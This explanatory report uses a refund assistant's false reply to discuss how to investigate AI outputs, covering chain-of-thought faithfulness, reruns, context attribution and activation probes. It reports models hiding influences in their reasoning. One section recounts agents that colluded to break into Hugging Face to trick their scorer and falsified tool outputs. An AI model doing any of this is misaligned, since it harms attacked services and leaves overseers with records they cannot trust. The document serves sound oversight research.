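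Faithful reasoning can also be false. If the passage about returns led the model to wrongly assume that the return window had closed, and the reasoning includes that assumption, the reasoning is faithful. The investigator could use it to find where the mistake came from.

Researchers often treat a chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that in 244 of 1,000 papers from the preceding year that used chain of thought, researchers also treated it as a way to interpret the model. They did so in 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. These groups are small, but a wrong explanation in either field could hurt someone.

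### The hint test

To test whether reasoning is faithful, a researcher needs to know what really influenced an answer. Nobody can simply look this up, so the usual method is to plant an influence:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the answer in the hint.
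4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is then:

answers that followed the hint and acknowledged it ÷ all answers that followed the hint

If a model answers 100 questions, switches to the hinted answer on 30 and acknowledges the hint in 21 of those, its acknowledgment rate is 21 ÷ 30, or 70 percent. The other 70 answers don't count, because nothing suggests that the hint affected them.

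The third step assumes that the hint caused the switch, but models also change their answers by chance. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a research organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 science questions twice without hints. The model got 52 wrong on the first attempt and 16 of those right on the second. If the second attempt had included hints giving the correct answers, a careless researcher would have counted all 16 as cases of hidden influence. Hints that point to a randomly chosen wrong answer reduce this problem, because a model is less likely to pick that answer by chance.

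### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin, Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that features of a prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two reasoning models with hints in 2025. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time.

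Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts both studies and extends the test to 12 open-weight models from nine developers. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Five of the six added text to the prompt, and in 10,276 runs the model switched to the answer in that text. By his main measure, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate depended heavily on the kind of hint:

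| What the hint claimed | Share of reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question contained this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% |

Disclosure also varied by model, from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently disclose more, and two models with 32 billion parameters each, QwQ and OLMo 3.1, scored 56.3 and 81.0 percent. Longer reasoning was not a sign of fuller disclosure either. The model with the longest typical reasoning ranked tenth of the twelve.

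Models most often acknowledged hints that suggested cheating. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6 percent of the time and helpful hints less than 2 percent of the time. The study covers only one model and one kind of puzzle, but it should worry the shop because the passage about return windows is a helpful document, supplied by the shop's own software, and nothing about it looks like cheating.

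Investigators need the reasoning itself, because a trace that stores only the reply loses most of the acknowledgements of the hint. Young searched for words that signal an acknowledgement and found them in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young infers that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement. The explanation may be simpler, since a model that has to choose one of four options has little need to discuss the hint in its answer.

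### Three ways to count a mention

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test and 39 percent in the earlier one. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed between the tests. The two studies also used different instructions for deciding what counts as an acknowledgement, and these instructions greatly affect the score.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, had three automatic classifiers judge the same 10,276 cases:

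- A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4 percent.
- The same patterns, with a panel of three language models to judge whatever the patterns missed, found one in 82.6 percent.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which Young asked whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7 percent.

The gap was widest for the professor's opinion. The patterns and the panel found an acknowledgement in 97.3 percent of the 2,034 cases, while Claude found one in 53.9 percent. In 883 cases, the panel system found an acknowledgement and Claude did not, while the reverse happened in two cases.

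In a typical disputed text, the model notes that the professor chose B, works through some chemistry and says it reached B independently. A keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement. Claude doesn't, because the model presents the professor's view as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible and doesn't claim that any of the three classifiers is correct. Claude's stricter reading is more useful to an investigator. The model had chosen another answer before it saw the professor's opinion, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably untrue and would mislead her about why it chose B.

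The choice of classifier can reverse a comparison between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve under the panel system, with 98.9 percent, but seventh under Claude, while OLMo 3.1 rose from ninth to third. An organization choosing a model for its faithful reasoning could therefore pick a different one depending on which classifier's results it used.

No people labelled the cases, so nobody knows which classifier agrees best with a careful human reader. The panel saw only the first 4,000 characters of each reasoning text, or roughly 1,000 tokens. The typical text was longer than that for most models, so the panel could have missed an acknowledgement near the end.

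An investigator who searches stored reasoning for the word "return" is also using a pattern classifier. She will find texts that mention the passage, including some where it didn't affect the answer, and miss those that refer to it in other words.

### Steps that look important and steps that matter

The hint test produces one result for a whole chain of thought. A long chain contains hundreds of steps, and an investigator usually wants to know which of them led to the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by restarting the model from different points in its reasoning.

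They cut the text off just before a step, let the model continue 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer as before. Then they did the same from just after the step. The difference is the step's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here *s* is the text so far and *a* is the step. V is the chance of reaching the original answer before the step, and Q is the chance after it. In one geometry problem, the model wondered whether it had misread the set-up, and this changed nothing. Later it wondered whether it had misplaced a point, and found a wrong sign:

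0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42

Both steps are brief expressions of doubt, and a reader would have trouble saying which one saved the answer.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95 percent sure that it changed the chance by more than 0.1. Fewer than 2 percent of the steps in one small Qwen model's reasoning met this standard. The researchers then asked other language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text alone. The larger models did better than random guessing, but even the best scored only about a ninth of what the measurements would have allowed.

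Training the judges on labelled examples helped, mainly when the model's final answer was wrong. Of the 0.5 percent of steps that the stronger trained judges rated highest, 55 to 60 percent were consequential when the answer was wrong, compared with 8 to 16 percent when it was right. Du and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes may be easier to recognize than the insight behind a correct solution. This is mildly encouraging for someone investigating a false reply, but the judges were models rather than people, and the reasoning came from small models that were mostly solving maths problems.

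A step can be necessary and still have a low advantage. If a model would work out the same subtotal every time it started again, the step that contains the subtotal has an advantage of zero, even though the answer depends on it.

Du and colleagues also measured how a suggestion in the prompt affects the reasoning. They gave a Qwen model 100 stories in which readers had largely agreed that the writer was in the wrong. When the prompt suggested that the writer was not in the wrong, the model gave that answer 95 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent without the suggestion. The share of reasoning texts containing at least one consequential step fell from 58 percent without the suggestion to 15 percent with it. In most cases the suggestion had settled the answer before the reasoning began, so even a sentence acknowledging the suggestion might have had no effect on the answer.

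### When the task requires reasoning

The hints in these tests give the answer away, so a model can use them without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued in 2025 that the situation is different when a model can't do the task without its reasoning. Du and colleagues cite them for the observation that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

METR's 2025 study tested this idea on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. It used maths problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue in the prompt. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a sentence and adding 4,002. METR first asked each model to solve each clue without reasoning. If a model succeeded at most 1 percent of the time, METR concluded that it needed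 its chain of thought to use that clue.

METR then applied two definitions of faithfulness. Under the strict one, the reasoning has to state that the model used the clue, while under the relaxed one it only has to show every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. This reasoning fails the strict test because it gives a false source, but passes the relaxed one because it shows the calculation.

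Under the strict definition, the models were unreliable even with hard clues. Under the relaxed one, METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 runs in which the model had needed its reasoning. These findings don't contradict the hint tests, because a model may omit where an idea came from and still have to write out the work that the idea requires. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar division in one small model, where altered reasoning affected internal activity briefly in easy cases and lastingly in hard ones.

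METR also asked whether someone who doesn't know about the clue could tell that the model had used one. It showed OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the prompt, and o3 correctly identified 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and 96.2 percent of those that didn't. It did almost as well on clues that required no reasoning. Professional testers spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide their use of clues, but the resulting texts were odd enough to reveal it.

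These figures would look less impressive in the shop. Suppose its assistant handles 1,000 requests, a misleading passage affects 10 of the replies, and a detector works as well there as it did for METR:

10 × 0.993 ≈ 10 affected replies flagged

990 × 0.038 ≈ 38 unaffected replies flagged

About four in five of the flagged replies would be false alarms. An employee could read all 48, so the detector would still save a lot of work, but a flag on one customer's reply would prove little.

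METR acknowledges several limits. Its prompt pushed the models to use the clues because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85 percent of the time. The runs with and without clues also had different prompts and problems of different difficulty, which may have made detection easier. METR expects reasoning to be much less informative about simple behaviour, such as agreeing with a user to please them or taking a protected characteristic into account when reading a CV. It also warns that future models may no longer need written reasoning for tasks that require it now.

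### What OpenAI's agents wrote about their attack

A year later, METR had to find a motive in real records. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on computer-security tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

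METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seem to have broken in mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to their tasks. OpenAI had given the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Greenblatt (2026), an investigator from the research organization Redwood Research, writes in a summary that the most common reason in the agents' chains of thought was to learn about the scorer in order to trick it. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining login credentials.

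A log of network connections would not have shown whether an agent was looking for answers or for the scorer's code, since both could involve the same connections. The agents also planned over several days, divided up the work and reacted to each other's results, which is the kind of behaviour for which METR's earlier study found reasoning most informative. Their messages provide a second source of evidence, because the attack grew out of joint projects to trick the scorer, which the agents had already discussed at length.

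The finding still depends on records with known weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The data also missed a small part of the activity. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified a tool's output. The falsifications the investigators saw were small tests, and they saw no successful change to the source of the transcripts. But some agents had been working on ways to deceive readers of their records, so investigators can't treat the records as neutral.

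Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited the published report to thirty raw excerpts from the reasoning, and METR paraphrased some of the others. An ordinary customer would have had even less evidence if OpenAI had supplied only summaries. A count of stated reasons also leaves out any reasons missing from the text. The investigation provides good evidence of what most of the agents were trying to do, but it can't rule out other influences on them.

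### The refund customer's false reason

The false sentence about the return window is closer to the hint tests than to METR's hard clues. A model needs no long calculation to connect a refused refund with a closed return window, so it could write the sentence without reasoning about it first. If the provider returned all 80 tokens of reasoning, the investigator might find one of these:

| The reasoning | What it suggests |
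|---|---|
| Cites the passage and concludes that the window must have closed | The passage probably contributed, though the model might have made the same guess without it |
| Notes only that the refund was denied and that the customer needs an explanation | The passage may or may not have contributed |
| Works out that the order is nine days old and within the window | The model had the correct fact available, and the reply contradicts it |

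The second kind of text is the easiest to misread, because an employee may take the missing mention as proof that the passage played no part. How much the silence tells her depends on how often the model mentions things that influence it. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that the passage caused the false sentence and that it didn't. Suppose also that the reasoning never mentions a passage that had no effect. If *m* is the share of real influences that the reasoning mentions, the chance that the passage was the cause after all is:

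(1 − m) ÷ (2 − m)

| Share of influences mentioned | Where the figure comes from | Chance that the passage was the cause, despite the silence |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Young's average | 23% |
| 36% | Hints about an earlier answer | 39% |
| 2% | Helpful hints in logic puzzles | 49% |

The silence is moderate evidence in the passage's favour at the first rate and almost no evidence at the last. She doesn't know which rate applies to the shop's assistant, because all three come from other models answering exam questions or puzzles.

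The reasoning is still worth keeping if the shop can protect it. It can suggest a cause nobody had thought of, such as a badly worded tool description, and it can expose a contradiction like the one in the third kind of text. But it can't show whether the passage about returns misled the assistant. To test that, the shop would have to rerun the request without the passage.

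## Can rerunning a request show what caused the output?

A single rerun without the passage would prove little, because the assistant may give different answers to the same request. If the false sentence disappeared, the investigator couldn't tell whether the removal was the cause or the model had happened to write something else. To measure the effect of removing the passage, she first needs to know how much the replies vary when the request stays the same.

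### Why the same request gets different answers

The most familiar cause is random sampling. A model gives every possible next token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random in those proportions. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial that also uses a refund assistant as its example, give the formula, where *z* is a token's score and *T* is the temperature:

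pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, four tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The first token has a 64 percent chance of being chosen at temperature 1 and an 87 percent chance at 0.5. At 0.2, the temperature in the refund trace, its chance would be 99.6 percent. But if the second token scored 2.3, the first token's chance at 0.2 would drop to 73 percent. At low temperatures, replies therefore differ mainly where two continuations are almost tied. Hydari and Iqbal also show how a few different tokens could change an agent's action from looking up an order to asking to pass the case to a person.

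The software picks the same tokens when the seed and the scores are the same. At temperature zero, it skips the random choice and takes the highest-scoring token. Either method should give identical replies if the scores are identical, but the scores often differ between runs.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits for each score, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a machine that rounds every result to three digits:

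(1230 + 4) + 4 = 1230 + 4 = 1230

1230 + (4 + 4) = 1230 + 8 = 1240

Many engineers blamed the variation on processors that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives a different main cause. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, whose size varies with demand. The software divides its long sums differently for different batch sizes, which can change the results. The server would repeat its results exactly if it received the same batches, but the refund customer cannot control who else is using the service when she writes.

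The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that. When the engineers rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

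These differences can affect whether an answer is right. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

Reusing results stored in the server's cache can also vary the output, because it can change the order of the sums. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated this effect by sending requests one at a time, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed, in 80 multi-step tasks that required tools. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token. Switching it on changed the output of one small Qwen model in 37.4 percent of the tasks, and in 82.5 percent when the model's weights were compressed to four bits each, a common way to save memory. In a separate test on maths problems, some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable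 change in overall accuracy.

Finally, the provider may have changed the model or the software that runs it, and a seed can't undo that.

### The price of an exact repeat

Thinking Machines Lab's fix made the server slower. A job of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version therefore took 61.5 percent longer than ordinary software. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the open-source server software SGLang has since reduced the slowdown to about 34 percent.

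The delay can also affect customers who don't need repeatable answers. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a server produced 845 tokens a second for ten ordinary requests. When an eleventh request required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second. *LLM-42* proposes generating all text at full speed, then checking and correcting only the answers that must be repeatable. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the size and shape of each batch, and reports 15 to 324 percent more output than the approach Thinking Machines Lab used.

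SGLang's repeatable mode is optional, and it doesn't support the cache with one of SGLang's three methods for computing attention, a central step in these models. *Same Request, Different Answer* tested two other popular server programs, llama.cpp and vLLM, in versions that had no such mode. Some commercial services accept a seed, but Hydari and Iqbal note that these services may promise only their best effort to repeat an answer.

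A shop that runs its own open-weight model could therefore make its reruns repeatable, and the slowdown would hardly matter for a few hundred of them. But the reruns might not reproduce the original reply. If the assistant answered the customer in ordinary mode, the repeatable mode may add the numbers in a different order and consistently produce a sentence that differs from the one the customer received.

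### What a trace must hold for a rerun

Even a repeatable server needs the original input. For the second model call, the shop would need:

| What the rerun needs | Where the shop can look | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, messages and tool definitions, word for word and in order | Captured text on the model span | The instrumentation may have shortened or filtered it |
| Results of earlier tool calls | The captured messages | A new lookup may return something else |
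| Settings, such as temperature, seed, length limit and stop sequences | Attributes on the model span | The span may omit a setting that the shop left at the provider's default |
| Model version | Name of the responding model, and a fingerprint if there is one | The provider may have changed or withdrawn it |
| State of the cache | Number of input tokens served from the cache | The number doesn't restore the cache |

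OpenTelemetry has a recommended attribute for the number of cached tokens, so the investigator can at least check whether her reruns used the cache to the same extent. She shouldn't assume that a command to clear the cache has worked. In the tests for *Same Request, Different Answer*, one server's command reported success but didn't clear the cache.

To repeat the whole request and not just one model call, the shop also needs the version of the assistant's software that handled it, since a different version may retry failed calls or read the model's output differently. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the finished prompt, the action the software read from the model's output, the tool's result, and any retries and guardrail decisions.

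Rerunning the finished prompt is safer than rebuilding it from the template and data. Suppose the shop's template inserts the current date, and the investigator rebuilds the prompt a month later. The order that was nine days old is now about 39 days old, so the 30-day return window has closed. Reruns would keep producing the sentence that was originally false, but it would now be true.

Redaction can cause the same problem. If the shop replaced the delivery date with the word "DATE", the model in the rerun can't tell that the order is within the window, and it may claim more often that the window has closed. The shop can instead shift all the dates in the prompt by the same number of days, which keeps the order within the window. An invented customer name is less likely to matter, though the shop would have to test this to be sure. Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool stores only a short preview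 and a hash, which would not be enough for a rerun.

### Working the refund case

Suppose the shop has the complete prompt and access to the same model version. A counterfactual rerun then has six steps:

1. Decide what to count. Here it is any reply that claims the return window has closed, in whatever words.
2. Run the recorded prompt 100 times without changes. If the false claim never appears, the reconstruction is probably missing something.
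3. Make a second version of the prompt that differs in one respect. The investigator removes the passage about return windows.
4. Run this version 100 times too, alternating with the first so that busy periods and changes at the provider affect both equally.
5. Have someone label the 200 replies without knowing which version produced each one.
6. Compare the two rates.

The original call used seed 7. Reusing that seed for every run might produce 100 near-copies of one reply, so the investigator gives each run a different seed.

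The false claim appears in 62 of the 100 runs with the passage and 21 of the 100 without it, a difference of 41 percentage points. Another 200 runs would give slightly different numbers, so she also calculates the likely range:

√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100 + 0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.063

0.41 ± 1.96 × 0.063 ≈ 0.29 to 0.53

The 95 percent interval is about 29 to 53 points, well above zero. If she had run each version only ten times and found the claim in six runs of one and two of the other, the same formula would give an interval of about 1 to 79 points, which is too wide to be very useful.

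The passage therefore raises the rate of the false claim for this prompt. Removing it would not solve the problem, because the claim still appears in about one reply in five without it. Other orders and customers' messages might give different rates, so the shop should repeat the test on several complaints before rewriting its documents.

The investigator still doesn't know whether the passage caused this customer's false reply. At the measured rates, at most 21 of the 62 false replies would have been false without the passage, so the passage caused at least 41 of them, or about two-thirds. This customer's reply may be one of the others, and more runs can't show whether it is.

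The rates also don't show how the passage had its effect. The model might have misread the 30-day rule, or the words "return window" might have made a familiar excuse more likely. The investigator could change the passage to say that orders delivered nine days ago are eligible. If the rate stayed near 62 percent, a misreading would look less likely, but she would still be inferring the cause from the model's replies.

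### When two causes depend on each other

The bare "deny" was the other suspect. Suppose the investigator also tests prompts in which the denial includes its reason, again with 100 runs of each:

| | Bare "deny" | "Deny" with the reason |
|---|---|---|
| With the passage | 62 false replies | 4 false replies |
| Without the passage | 21 false replies | 3 false replies |

Removing the passage lowers the rate of false replies by 41 points when the denial gives no reason, but by only 1 point when it does. The passage mostly does harm when the model has to supply its own reason. The investigator therefore can't assign separate shares of the blame to the passage and the missing reason. Starting from the original prompt, removing the passage prevents 41 false replies and adding the reason prevents 58, for a total of 99, but there were only 62 to prevent. The shop's choice is easier, since adding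 the reason nearly eliminates the problem and lets it keep a useful document.

Testing one change at a time can also miss a cause. If the prompt contained two passages about return windows, removing just one might not change the output because the other would still be there. The investigator would conclude that neither passage affected the output unless she also tried removing both together.

### Edited prompts and simulated tools

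Removing a passage may leave a prompt unlike anything the assistant normally receives. If the instructions mention "the three passages below" and only two follow, the mismatch itself may affect the output. To test for this, the investigator can replace the passage with one of similar length on an unrelated subject, such as gift wrapping. If removal and replacement reduce how often the output appears by about the same amount, the gap in the text probably didn't cause the drop.

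A single model call is safe to rerun because the model only writes text, but rerunning the whole assistant could pay a real refund. The shop therefore has to replace the payment function with a simulation. It can reuse recorded results only while the assistant repeats its recorded steps. If the first model call proposes a 500-dollar refund in the rerun, the trace contains no result for that request. The shop can run its policy engine to get the verdict, but it has to invent the payment service's response. If the simulation always reports success, the rerun can't show what the assistant does when a payment fails. If the assistant's reply to the customer changes, someone also has to decide what the customer would have written next.

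Rerunning a whole agent also requires more repetitions than rerunning one model call, because differences can build up from step to step, as in Seyedghorban and colleagues' delay tests on ChatDev.

### Scoring many passages at once

The investigator already suspected one passage. Without a suspect, every sentence in the prompt might need testing, and a long prompt may contain a hundred sentences. Testing each with 100 runs would take 10,000 runs. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs fewer runs, and named the problem context attribution. The method looks for text that led the model to make a statement, whether or not the text supports it. An ordinary citation tool might find no source for the false claim about the return window, since no passage in the prompt supports it.

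ContextCite doesn't generate new replies. It removes a random selection of sentences from the prompt, computes the probability that the model would write the recorded statement after what remains, and repeats this with other selections. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here *p* is the probability of the statement, and each *v* is 1 if a sentence stayed in the prompt and 0 if it didn't. Each weight *w* is the score for that sentence. The fitting procedure sets most of the weights to zero because usually only a few sentences matter. One example in the paper needed 32 shortened prompts to score 98 sentences.

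When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, it needed only 32 shortened prompts to match or beat the alternatives they tried, including removing one sentence at a time. They also hid malicious instructions in documents, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 percent of the time. This makes it a good way for the shop to find text that may have caused the output, including a sentence nobody would have thought to test.

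The formula assumes that the sentences' effects roughly add up, which fails in cases such as the passage and the bare "deny". The method also scores the exact recorded wording, so if removing a sentence makes the model reword the same false claim, the score may overstate the effect the customer would notice.

Newer methods need less computation or limit the error. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents AT2, which learns to predict the scores from attention weights, the numbers that govern how much a model draws on each earlier token. AT2 takes less than half as long as one pass of the prompt through the model. In a question-answering test, passages selected using AT2's scores improved the answers more than passages selected using a formula fitted to 32 shortened prompts. Raw attention is less dependable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that it worked almost as well as ContextCite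 on one model but poorly on the other.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, point out that such methods come with no guarantee of accuracy. Their own algorithm estimates the effect of removing each part of a prompt, and they prove how many model evaluations it needs for a chosen error ε:

evaluations ∝ √log(1 ÷ ε) ÷ ε

Halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations needed. The formula doesn't include the prompt's length, so a very long prompt needs no more evaluations than a moderately long one, although each one takes longer. Liaw and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, no algorithm can do fundamentally better.

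The guarantee applies only if the model is "stable", which roughly means that the joint effects of groups of tokens shrink quickly as the groups get larger. Measurements on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, were consistent with this, but the shop's model may not be stable. The algorithm also reduces the model's attention to a token instead of deleting the token, and researchers haven't agreed on the right way to do this. Even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing one passage at a time would give each of two duplicate passages a score of zero.

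| Method | Work for a prompt of 98 sentences | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one sentence at a time | 98 evaluations | Probability of the recorded statement |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 evaluations in the published tests | Probability of the recorded statement |
| AT2 | Less than one evaluation, once trained | Attention weights |
| Liaw and colleagues' algorithm | Depends on the accuracy required, up to about one evaluation per sentence | Full access to the model's calculations |

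If the shop's provider returns only replies, the shop can't use any of these methods on the model that answered the customer. It could use them on an open-weight model, but the scores would show what influenced that model. The shop would then have to confirm each suspect with ordinary reruns of its own assistant. It should confirm suspects on fresh runs in any case. If it tested 20 harmless passages at the 95 percent level, the chance that at least one would look guilty is:

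1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

### Testing the reasons a model gives

Reruns can also check a model's recorded reasoning. The hint test plants an influence and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out a check that starts from the reasoning instead. It takes a factor given as decisive in the reasoning, changes it in the prompt, and tests whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. The pair of runs scores 0 if the reasoning explains the difference between them and −1 if it doesn't.

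Suppose the recorded reason for refusing a refund is the 30-day limit. The investigator changes the limit in the passage to 365 days and runs the prompt another 100 times. If 60 replies still contain the claim that the window has closed, the length of the window can't have mattered much. If only 20 do, the result supports the recorded reason. Other factors may also have contributed, because this check covers only the reasons in the record.

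Pres and colleagues argue for a research programme and don't measure how often models would pass such checks. They also want developers to train models on the checks, so that the models' stated reasons better predict their behaviour. They acknowledge that a model could learn to pass a check by giving cautious, unhelpful answers that never contradict each other. For example, an assistant could tell every customer "your request could not be completed". Its answers would be consistent, but the refund customer would still not know that she could ask for approval.

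## What would a look inside the model add to the trace?

Reruns can show that the passage about return windows made the false reply more likely, but not whether the model misread the 30-day rule or just repeated a familiar excuse. To tell these apart, the investigator would need to examine the calculations the model ran between reading the prompt and writing the reply, which the shop's trace doesn't include.

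### Activations

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer uses the list and those for earlier tokens to calculate a result, which it adds to the list. The model then uses the last layer's list to score every possible next token. The numbers in between are called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) compares them to brain activity because they carry information that nobody can easily read. At the end of the refund prompt, they might encode that the order is nine days old and that the payment failed, but usually no single number stands for either fact.

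The model span contains no activations, because the provider returns only text and metadata such as token counts. The provider's server normally discards the activations soon after the reply. A company that ran its own model could save them, but they take up a lot of space.

### Storing activations or recomputing them

Suppose the assistant's model has 80 layers, each layer produces 8,192 numbers per token, and each number takes two bytes:

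80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.31 MB per token

The second model call had 2,260 input tokens and 120 output tokens:

2,380 × 1.31 MB ≈ 3.1 GB

The text of the same call takes up about 10 kB, so the activations take up roughly 300,000 times as much space. The shop's retention plan keeps 1,200 conversations at a time. If each conversation had one model call, the text would take up 12 MB and the activations about 3.7 TB. The activation figures don't include the intermediate results inside each layer.

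An investigator who has the model's weights, the fixed numbers that training produced, can recompute the activations after a complaint, so nobody has to store them. The same tokens and weights produce the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. The investigator needs a hash of the weights and a record of the exact tokens, including any reasoning and the markers that the chat template added. The record should contain tokens rather than just text because software can sometimes split the same text into tokens in more than one way. At four bytes per token, the record takes about 9.5 kB, plus 32 bytes for a typical hash.

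The company also has to keep the weights. A model of this size would have around 70 billion, which take up 140 GB at two bytes each. The activations of 45 such calls take up about as much space, but the company needs only one copy of the weights for all the requests that the model handled.

The investigator feeds in the recorded reply along with the prompt, so the model doesn't choose any words and the temperature and seed have no effect. As with reruns, she needs the original prompt, not a redacted one. She can check her copy of the weights against the recorded hash, but she still has to trust that the software hashed the weights it was using.

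### Looking for one fact with a probe

A probe tests activations for one concept that a researcher has chosen in advance. The classifier that Zheng, Wu and colleagues trained to find faulty steps in agents' logs was a probe. Li and colleagues built a simpler one for their study of reasoning in a small Qwen model:

1. They generated thousands of pairs of playlist requests, one acceptable and one harmful or hateful, with similar wording.
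2. They averaged the model's activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that represents the difference between the groups.
3. They averaged the activations within each step of the model's reasoning and measured how closely the result pointed in that direction.

The calculation for the second step is short:

direction = average for unsafe requests − average for safe requests

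The shop could do the same with pairs of refund prompts, one for an order inside the return window and one for an order outside it. If the probe indicated "inside" just before the false sentence, a misreading of the rule would look less likely. The length of the window should also vary across the pairs, because if every late order were more than 30 days old, the probe might learn to detect large numbers instead of expired windows.

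A probe can also find information that the model encodes but doesn't use. The model might have encoded the correct status of the order but written its excuse without using that information. The investigator has to change the encoded information to find out whether it affected the reply.

### Changing an activation

An intervention changes some of a model's activations while it runs, without changing the prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an intervention on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the activity representing Texas and added activity representing California, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had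 identified the state and used it to find the capital, although neither the prompt nor the original answer mentioned Texas.

In the refund case, the investigator could suppress the activity inside the model that represented an expired return window and check whether the false claim became less likely. If it did, the model had probably drawn a wrong conclusion about the order; otherwise, it had more likely repeated a familiar excuse. She would first have to find that activity, and she may not know what to look for.

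### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps the steps that led to one output token, without requiring the researcher to guess them beforehand. Lindsey and colleagues used a method that a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes in detail:

1. They trained a replacement model that imitates parts of the original. Its building blocks, called features, often respond to a single recognizable concept. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
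2. They ran a prompt and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. Error terms filled the gaps between the replacement and the original.
3. They removed the weak contributions and grouped the remaining features by meaning.
4. They suppressed or swapped groups of features in the original model to test whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

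In one example, the model added 36 and 59, and the graph contained two main paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used a memorized fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

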